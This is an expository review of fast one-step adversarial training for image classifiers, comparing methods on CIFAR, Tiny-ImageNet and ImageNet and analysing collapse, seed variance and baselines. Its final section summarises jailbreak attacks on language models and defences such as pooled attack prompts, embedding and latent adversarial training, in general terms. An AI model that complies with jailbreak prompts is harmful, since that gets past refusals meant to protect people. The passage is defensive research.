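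The researchers published their own benchmark in April 2026 to isolate the effect of the algorithm. They rewrote every method in one codebase and used each to train models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet for 100 epochs, with three seeds and no extra data. They used ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. All runs use the same schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls, along with batches of 128 and random crops and flips. The final tests use the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

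The next table gives selected CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Seconds | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 GB |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 GB |
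| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 GB |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 GB |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 2.50 GB |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% | 2,121 | 1.40 GB |
| PGD without averaging | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 GB |
| PGD with averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |

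Differences in training time below about 10% are probably due to the machine, so they don't show which method is faster. FGSM-RS-CS finished 4% sooner than FGSM-RS, even though it can't need less computation, because it is the same method with an added penalty on sudden changes in the loss. LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,344 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number and size of images.

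This affects Pan and Yao's list of efficient methods, which contains every method for which no other is both faster and more accurate under AutoAttack. Five methods qualify on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI is excluded because LIET was 42 seconds faster and 0.10 points more robust, but neither difference is large enough to distinguish the two methods.

The memory column is more reliable. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI peaked at 18.57 GB, while FGSM-UAP, which uses the same penalty but stores one perturbation for the whole dataset, peaked at 4.58 GB. The difference is 14 GB, but the two buffers that FGSM-PGI needs should take only 9.8 GB. The program probably holds a temporary copy of a buffer at some point, and the GPU must have room for it, so measuring memory use is better than calculating it.

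### What the standard deviations reveal

ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points on CIFAR-10 is too large for ordinary variation between runs. If two runs score a and the third scores b, then

$$\text{mean} = \frac{2a+b}{3}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{3}}$$

A mean of 32.46 and a standard deviation of 25.27 give a ≈ 47 and b ≈ 3, so two ELLE runs probably worked and one failed. Applying the same formulas to the other columns gives consistent estimates for the failed run, which had about 88% clean accuracy, 47% under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. The two good runs had about 53% under PGD-10, so on that test alone the failed run would have looked six points worse but still usable.

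For FGSM-RS, the formulas fit two runs with about 46% accuracy under AutoAttack and one with about 37%. The lower figure nearly matches the 37.28% from plain FGSM training, which suggests that this run collapsed early and that its checkpoint was saved before the collapse.

Plain FGSM training collapsed in every run of Pan's repetition, at epochs 19 to 21 of 100. Its standard deviation of only 0.30 points, among the lowest in the benchmark, is therefore not evidence of stable training. The variation is small because the runs fail at almost the same point, and selecting the best checkpoint then returns a model from the first fifth of training. The reported training time of 1,996 seconds includes the other four fifths, which did not improve the selected model.

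A table of best checkpoints can therefore hide many failures. Pan counted 11 collapsed runs in the benchmark's released training records for CIFAR-10, or about one in six of the 63 runs (21 methods with three seeds each). Reporting the epoch of the best checkpoint and the accuracy of the last checkpoint would make such runs visible.

NuAT does well on only one of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it is the most robust of the fast methods in the benchmark, and its results vary little. On CIFAR-100 it reaches only 14.41% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy varies by 14 points. On Tiny-ImageNet its robustness is consistently low, at 10.20% with a standard deviation of 0.44. The likely cause is its penalty weight, since Pan had to reduce the weight of the same penalty on both datasets in his own method. NuAT goes from first among the fast methods to last, although Pan and Yao say that the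 ranking of methods is broadly the same on all three datasets.

The benchmark paper leaves out one failure. Its Tiny-ImageNet table has no row for N-FGSM with the AAER penalty, although its other two tables have one. Pan reports the result as 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65, which two runs at 17.0% and 0.5% would produce.

Training with three seeds will usually expose a method that fails often, but not one that fails rarely. If a method collapses in a third of its runs, there is a 30% chance that all three runs will succeed. If it collapses in a tenth of its runs, the chance is 73%.

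### Does one-step training match PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or exceed the robustness of PGD training at much lower cost. Whether this is true depends on which PGD result one uses. FGSM-PGI beats PGD training without averaging by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10. Against PGD training with averaging, it falls slightly short:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds | Peak memory |
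|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 GB |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD with averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 2,657 | 2.52 GB |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD with averaging | 57.62% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 7,015 | 1.39 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-PGI | 47.89% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 | 18.57 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD with averaging | 48.07% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 | 4.56 GB |

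The 0.6-point gap on the two CIFAR datasets is several times larger than chance would explain, but the 0.22-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet could be chance. LIET's 0.11-point lead over averaged PGD there could also be chance, although Pan and Yao say LIET surpasses it. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD is also 2.6 points more accurate on clean images.

The fair comparison for the one-step methods is PGD with weight averaging, because they use averaging too. The paper is unclear about which methods use it. It says that weight averaging and label smoothing apply to every method, but it lists PGD training with and without averaging as separate rows.

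The memory figures suggest that only the plain PGD run did without an averaged copy of the weights. On CIFAR-10, it peaks at 1.30 GB, while PGD with averaging, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM all peak at 1.39 GB. The same 0.09 GB difference appears on Tiny-ImageNet.

The tables don't show whether the plain PGD run used label smoothing. Readers can check the code, since each run loads a common configuration file and then one for its method, according to the Pan and Yao project page.

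The plain PGD result is also unusually weak. Jia and colleagues reported 48.68% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 that apparently had no averaging either, over four points more than the benchmark's 44.33%. Their FGSM-MEP run reached 49.00%. The two kinds of training are therefore about level when neither uses averaging, and PGD leads by about half a point on the CIFAR datasets when both do. One-step training comes close to PGD in well under half the time, but a five-point lead over PGD is due more to a weak baseline than to the method.

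Applying averaging to every method doesn't make the comparison neutral, although Pan and Yao assume it does, because averaging helps unstable methods most. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, plain averaging added eight points to the best checkpoint of an FGSM-RS run that later collapsed, while a similar average added only half a point to a stable run with a penalty. Averaging every method therefore probably makes the gaps between them look smaller.

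### Who ran the comparison, and who has repeated it

Chao Pan and Xin Yao wrote some of the methods they compare, namely LIET and the three versions of FGSM-UAP, and helped develop the CR attack. Even authors who try to treat all methods equally usually know best how to set up their own. LIET's own paper uses different settings for different datasets, while NuAT in the benchmark seems to have kept a weight that suits only CIFAR-10.

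The results don't show obvious favouritism, though. On CIFAR-10, all three versions of FGSM-UAP rank below FGSM-PGI and NuAT, which come from other groups. The code, settings and results are public, so others can test whether a different setting changes a method's results.

A comparison by Zhao and colleagues shares no authors with the benchmark and covers many of the same methods on the same datasets, using a ResNet-18 trained for 110 epochs. Each cell below gives AutoAttack accuracy from the benchmark, then from their comparison.

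| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% / 48.60% | 26.29% / 25.65% | 19.55% / 17.00% |
| GAT | 49.15% / 47.68% | 22.06% / 23.11% | 11.33% / 10.82% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% / 43.92% | 25.37% / 22.30% | 17.87% / 12.64% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% / 44.54% | 24.86% / 22.81% | 18.79% / 12.71% |
| Free training | 44.34% / 44.37% | 21.76% / 20.23% | 13.51% / 13.67% |
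| FGSM-RS | 43.09% / 42.80% | 21.42% / 18.72% | 16.33% / 13.09% |

In both comparisons, FGSM-PGI ranks first among these six methods on every dataset, and GAT ranks second on CIFAR-10 but last on Tiny-ImageNet. These findings look solid, but the middle of the ranking is less certain. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM trails FGSM-PGI by 0.8 points in the benchmark and by 4.3 points in the other comparison.

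Some rows in the second comparison may come from shorter training runs than the paper describes, which would put N-FGSM at a disadvantage against FGSM-PGI. Zhao and colleagues say that all methods use the same schedule, in which the learning rate stays at 0.1 until epoch 100. Jia and colleagues saw FGSM-RS collapse on all three datasets with that schedule, but in this comparison its best and final results are identical in every column on all three, as are those of N-FGSM and free training. The 42.80% for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 is also close to the 42.92% that Jia and colleagues measured with a 30-epoch cyclic schedule.

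They also compare the one-step methods with LAS-AWP, a ten-step method that learns its attack settings and perturbs the weights during training. It reached 49.46% on CIFAR-10, 27.23% on CIFAR-100 and 18.21% on Tiny-ImageNet, 0.9 to 1.6 points higher than FGSM-PGI. This agrees with the benchmark's finding that good multi-step training still performs slightly better.

Both comparisons use ordinary photographs, and their rankings may not hold for other kinds of images. For example, N-FGSM is reliable on CIFAR-10 but failed on the medical images of PathMNIST in *SORA*'s experiments.

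### Three worked choices

Someone with half an hour on a GPU like the benchmark's can train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM-RS-CS, which takes 30 minutes and reaches 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three runs with different seeds take 91 minutes, less than the 117 minutes of a single averaged PGD run. FGSM-PGI takes 14 minutes longer per run than FGSM-RS-CS and is 1.25 points more robust.

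On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM is the better choice when training time is limited. It matches FGSM-RS-CS (18.79% against 18.74%) in 2.3 hours instead of 2.8, and it has no penalty weight to set. For images unlike those in the benchmark, SORA is worth trying alongside N-FGSM, since it also makes two passes per batch and stayed robust on PathMNIST. The PathMNIST result comes from the SORA paper itself, so the checks above matter even more.

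The next user has plenty of time but a GPU with only 8 GB of memory, and wants to train on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI needs 18.57 GB, so it won't fit unless the program keeps the stored perturbations in the computer's main memory. This is feasible because each batch needs only about 6 MB from each buffer. LIET is simpler because it already fits, with a peak of 4.61 GB. It trains in 3.2 hours and reaches 19.88% robust accuracy, which is at least as good as FGSM-PGI. Averaged PGD also fits, at 4.56 GB, because its attack steps run one after another and reuse the same memory, but it takes 7.9 hours to reach about the same robustness.

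A user who needs the highest robustness on CIFAR-10 should choose averaged PGD. It takes 73 minutes longer than FGSM-PGI and gives 0.6 points more robustness and 2.6 points more clean accuracy. It also has no penalty weight to tune, and it showed little variation on any of the three datasets.

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, Pan's one-step method scores slightly higher than averaged PGD, and one run takes about half as long. But its penalty weights need tuning for each dataset. For CIFAR-100, his appendix lists 28 runs with other settings, in addition to the four he reports as his result. At about an hour each, those 28 runs together took more than ten times as long as one averaged PGD run. Someone with the same kind of data can reuse his weights, but new data may require another search.

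If robustness matters more than compute, changing the network helps more than choosing between the best training methods. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, moving from a ResNet-18 to a wide ResNet raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training by three points, about five times the gap between FGSM-PGI and averaged PGD.

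## Larger images, larger perturbations and language models

Most comparisons of fast methods use images 32 or 64 pixels wide and perturbations of up to 8/255. Larger images, larger perturbations and different networks change how well one-step training works.

### ImageNet

Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs on eight GPUs. They compared free training (m = 4) and FGSM-RS with FGSM-BP, which starts each attack from the previous batch's perturbations. They could not run the versions that store a start for every image, because one such buffer would take about 770 GB. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50:

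| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 48.67% | 32.66% | 0.00% | 44.5 |
| Free, m = 4 | 48.28% | 33.08% | 12.92% | 127.7 |
| FGSM-BP | 49.10% | 34.93% | 14.33% | 63.7 |

FGSM-RS does not collapse at 4/255, the usual budget on ImageNet. FGSM-BP improves on it by 2.3 points at that budget and by 0.4 points at 2/255, but takes 43% longer to train. The increase was the same on CIFAR-10, where it came from the penalty on changes in the network's outputs. FGSM-RS ends up with no robustness only at 8/255, where FGSM-BP retains some.

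Free training probably took so long because Jia and colleagues did not divide the number of epochs by m. They seem not to have done so on CIFAR-10 either.

The comparison leaves out PGD training. Judging by the same group's other papers, FGSM-BP takes 30% as long as PGD training and is half a point behind it at 4/255 and almost seven points behind at 8/255. FGSM-SDI, which uses a generator to compute a starting perturbation for each image, matches PGD training at 8/255 and takes only 5% longer than FGSM-BP. A starting perturbation made for the image seems to help much more on ImageNet at 8/255 than on CIFAR-10, where it hardly mattered whether a stored one came from the same image. Differences between the papers' settings may account for part of the gap.

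None of these ImageNet comparisons includes AutoAttack. At 8/255, the free-trained network kept 19.46% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 12.92% under PGD-50. Since extra steps of the same attack lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, a different attack could easily lower it further.

De Jorge and colleagues tested N-FGSM on ImageNet, where it was slightly more robust than FGSM-RS. Its accuracy under PGD-50 was 1.2 points higher at both 2/255 and 4/255, but its clean accuracy at 4/255 was three points lower. At 6/255, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.08%, while FGSM-RS reached 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%.

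Single runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion at the same budget gave the opposite result. Near the budget where collapse begins, chance or small differences in settings may determine which method fails, so one successful ImageNet run is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy also matters when ranking the better methods. *SORA* reports that the AAER penalty reached 17.18% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.4 points below the paper's own method, and 48.26% clean accuracy, nine points below the paper's 57.26%.

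An older way to save time on ImageNet was to shorten the multi-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses a method called LLR, which penalises the largest error of a linear approximation to the loss within the perturbation budget. A more linear loss needs fewer attack steps, and the paper reports training five times faster than ordinary adversarial training. It also claims the best robustness of its time on ImageNet at 4/255.

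### Budgets above 8/255

A single gradient becomes a less reliable guide as the budget grows. De Jorge and colleagues compared N-FGSM with PGD-10 training on a PreAct ResNet-18 at several budgets. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD-50 for N-FGSM, then for PGD-10 training:

| Dataset | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.09% / 68.29% | 48.12% / 51.33% | 36.43% / 39.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.50% / 40.59% | 26.46% / 28.55% | 18.95% / 21.20% |
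| SVHN | 72.53% / 74.76% | 45.63% / 53.95% | 26.13% / 37.65% |

The gap between N-FGSM and PGD training grows with the perturbation budget on all three datasets, but by very different amounts. At 12/255 it is 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.5 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. N-FGSM did not collapse on SVHN, so avoiding collapse is not enough to match PGD training.

Adding a second step does not solve the problem either. Two-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 averaged 9.60% at 16/255, with a standard deviation of 13.37 points over three runs, so at least one run failed. N-FGSM reached 27.67% at the same perturbation size with one fewer pass per batch.

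PGD tests also overestimate robustness more as the perturbation budget grows. N-FGSM's accuracy was 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50 at 8/255, and 8.7 points lower at 16/255 (19.00% against 27.67%).

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, used AutoAttack to compare their ELLE penalty with other methods that keep the loss close to linear. One of these, CURE, penalises the difference between the gradients at the clean image and at its FGSM example. The results are for CIFAR-10:

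| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLR | 42.18% | 16.92% | 42.81% |
| CURE | 43.60% | 18.25% | 52.49% |
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% | 44.35% |
| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | 59.73% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | 59.21% |
| PGD-10 | 46.95% | 24.77% | 59.64% |

The best linearity penalty is 2.3 points below PGD training at 8/255 and 6.5 points below it at 16/255. N-FGSM scored 19.00% in de Jorge and colleagues' tests, which is not meaningfully better than these penalties. However, LIET matched PGD training at 16/255 in its own paper's tests, but lost clean accuracy.

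ELLE-A, the adaptive version of ELLE, starts with no penalty. It switches to the full penalty when the measured linearity error rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far, then lets the penalty decay. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say the adaptive penalty helps most at large budgets, but in the table it helps at 8/255 and makes no clear difference at 16/255. ELLE-A's advantage over GradAlign at 16/255 is in clean accuracy. GradAlign's clean accuracy varied by 15 points between runs, so some of its runs probably failed.

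The same paper reports that N-FGSM collapses at large budgets or on long schedules, whereas de Jorge and colleagues saw no collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, or in a long run at 8/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the term "delayed catastrophic overfitting" for a method that works at one budget or training length and collapses at a larger one. A successful 30-epoch run at 8/255 therefore doesn't show that a method is safe in general. In one of their experiments at 12/255, adding ELLE to N-FGSM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.18% to 26.35%.

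Output penalties also combine well with strong noise. At 10/255 on CIFAR-10, GAT reached 43.34% accuracy under PGD-50, N-FGSM reached 41.56%, and N-FGSM with GAT's penalty reached 44.97%. GAT and NuAT collapse at larger budgets with their usual attack, but de Jorge and colleagues saw no collapse when they replaced it with N-FGSM's attack.

Training with a larger budget than the one used in testing gives mixed results. When de Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM at 12/255 and tested it at 8/255, robust accuracy rose by two points to 50.23%, but clean accuracy fell by nine points to 71.46%. Training at 16/255 lowered robust accuracy to 46.46% and clean accuracy to 63.18%.

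A perturbation budget can also be too large for any classifier to be robust. If a photo of a cat and a photo of a dog differ by at most 40 units in any pixel value, the image halfway between them is within 20 units of both, so no classifier can be robust on both photos at a budget of 20/255. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore stop at 26/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN, following earlier measurements of the smallest distance between test and training images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is already low at 24/255, where N-FGSM correctly classified 40.16% of clean images and 15.30% of those attacked with PGD-50.

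At these budgets, certified training becomes competitive. It computes the range each value inside the network can take when the input varies within the budget, and uses these ranges to bound the worst-case loss. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) combines such bounds with N-FGSM's attack. On CIFAR-10, its methods matched or beat ELLE-A under AutoAttack at budgets of 20/255 and above. One of them, Exp-IBP, also gave proofs of robustness for a non-negligible share of images. The paper recommends these methods as baselines for preventing collapse on easier datasets such as CIFAR-10, but how well they work on ImageNet remains an open question.

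### Wider networks and transformers

The network also affects the budget at which one-step training collapses. De Jorge and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10: VGG-16, an older design without the shortcut connections of a ResNet, a PreAct ResNet-18, and a wide ResNet. These are their PGD-50 results at 8/255:

| Training | VGG-16 | PreAct ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
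| FGSM-RS | – | 46.08% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 44.30% | 48.12% | 49.53% |
| PGD-10 | – | 51.33% | 52.58% |

On VGG-16, plain FGSM training works at 8/255 and collapses only at 10/255. On the wide ResNet, even FGSM-RS collapses at 8/255, although it works on the smaller ResNet with the same schedule. A setting that works in a quick test on a small network can therefore fail on a larger one.

At 8/255, the wide ResNet scores 1.4 points higher than the small network with N-FGSM and 1.3 points higher with PGD training. At 16/255, it is barely better with PGD training (32.50% against 32.22%) and worse with N-FGSM (25.01% against 27.67%), even with the N-FGSM noise range doubled to prevent a collapse.

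GradAlign was harder to transfer. On CIFAR-100, the wide network needed a larger penalty weight than the small one to avoid collapse. On SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for budgets of 6/255 and above. At 12/255, GradAlign's clean accuracy was 19.53%, close to what a network would get by giving the same answer for every image. They don't rule out that a longer search would find a working setting, but it would use up the time saved by fast training.

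Vision transformers differ more from these networks because they divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, whereas a ResNet applies the same small filters across the image. *SORA* tested its method on a vision transformer and three kinds of convolutional network, using one fixed group of settings. It reports that SORA was the only fast method to match or beat the best robustness in every combination of dataset and network. That is encouraging for anyone who can't run a search for settings on a new network, though the claim comes from the method's own developers.

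### Spending more on data and compute

The opposite approach is to use more computation for training, as the developers of the leading RobustBench models do with generated images. Pan and Yao warn that hundreds of millions of such images can make training and test data harder to separate, which would make measured robustness too high.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. Their best model reached about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255, three points above the previous record. The best ResNet-18 in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached 50.49% without extra data. Scale therefore added more than 20 points, while the choice among the better fast methods changes the result by one or two.

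The curves that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results level off near 90%, and they judged that scaling alone could not practically take robustness far beyond their record. They estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Part of the remaining gap to 100% is therefore due to these mislabeled test images.

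One-step training could get more out of a large compute budget, because it processes 5.5 times as many images as PGD-10 training in the same number of passes. But training at this scale combines wide networks with long schedules, and both make collapse more likely. A collapse late in such a run would also waste far more compute than one on a ResNet-18. It is unclear from the small-scale results whether processing more images would make up for the weaker attack.

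### Language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Adversarial training of these models mostly targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse.

An attack on a language model has to replace whole tokens, since it can't change them by small amounts as it could pixels. It can use gradients to find replacements that might help, but it then has to test them. Testing 500 candidates at each of 500 steps takes 250,000 forward passes for one prompt, so running the attack afresh for every training example would be impractical.

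Reusing old attacks is one way to reduce the computation. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) keep a pool of attack prompts during training and improve some of them a little at each update, instead of starting every attack from scratch. This is the text equivalent of a stored start, and they took the idea from fast adversarial training of image classifiers.

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) avoid the token search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* by perturbing the embeddings with gradient steps, much as PGD perturbs pixels. They train the model to refuse harmful requests despite the perturbation. The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text. One version also trains on ordinary conversations, since a model trained only to refuse could learn to refuse everything.

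They report that attacking embeddings takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching over tokens. In tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, training against embedding attacks made the models substantially more robust to attacks that use real text and kept them useful. This robustness to text attacks is not guaranteed, because swapping a token can change the embedding much more than the perturbations used in training.

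Adversarial training can also perturb a model's hidden states, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) do this in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They report better resistance to jailbreaks than the *HarmBench* method, with orders of magnitude less compute.

As with images, defences look weaker when tested with several attacks. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counts a defence as broken on a request if at least one of several attacks succeeds, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks. By this measure, earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests. Training on a mixture of token and embedding attacks brought this below 20% and took about as long as training on embedding attacks alone.

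The embedding and hidden-state methods save compute by avoiding the token search, but they still take several gradient steps per attack. Their results therefore don't show whether training with a one-step attack would cause catastrophic overfitting in a language model.

Stored starts also appeared in earlier work on models that classify text. In *Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training in Natural Language Understanding*, Li and Qiu (2021) keep an accumulated perturbation for each token in the vocabulary and start the attack from it wherever that token appears. The size of the buffer holding these perturbations depends on the vocabulary, not on the amount of training text. For the base version of BERT, a language model with about 30,500 tokens and 768 numbers per embedding, the buffer would take about 94 MB.
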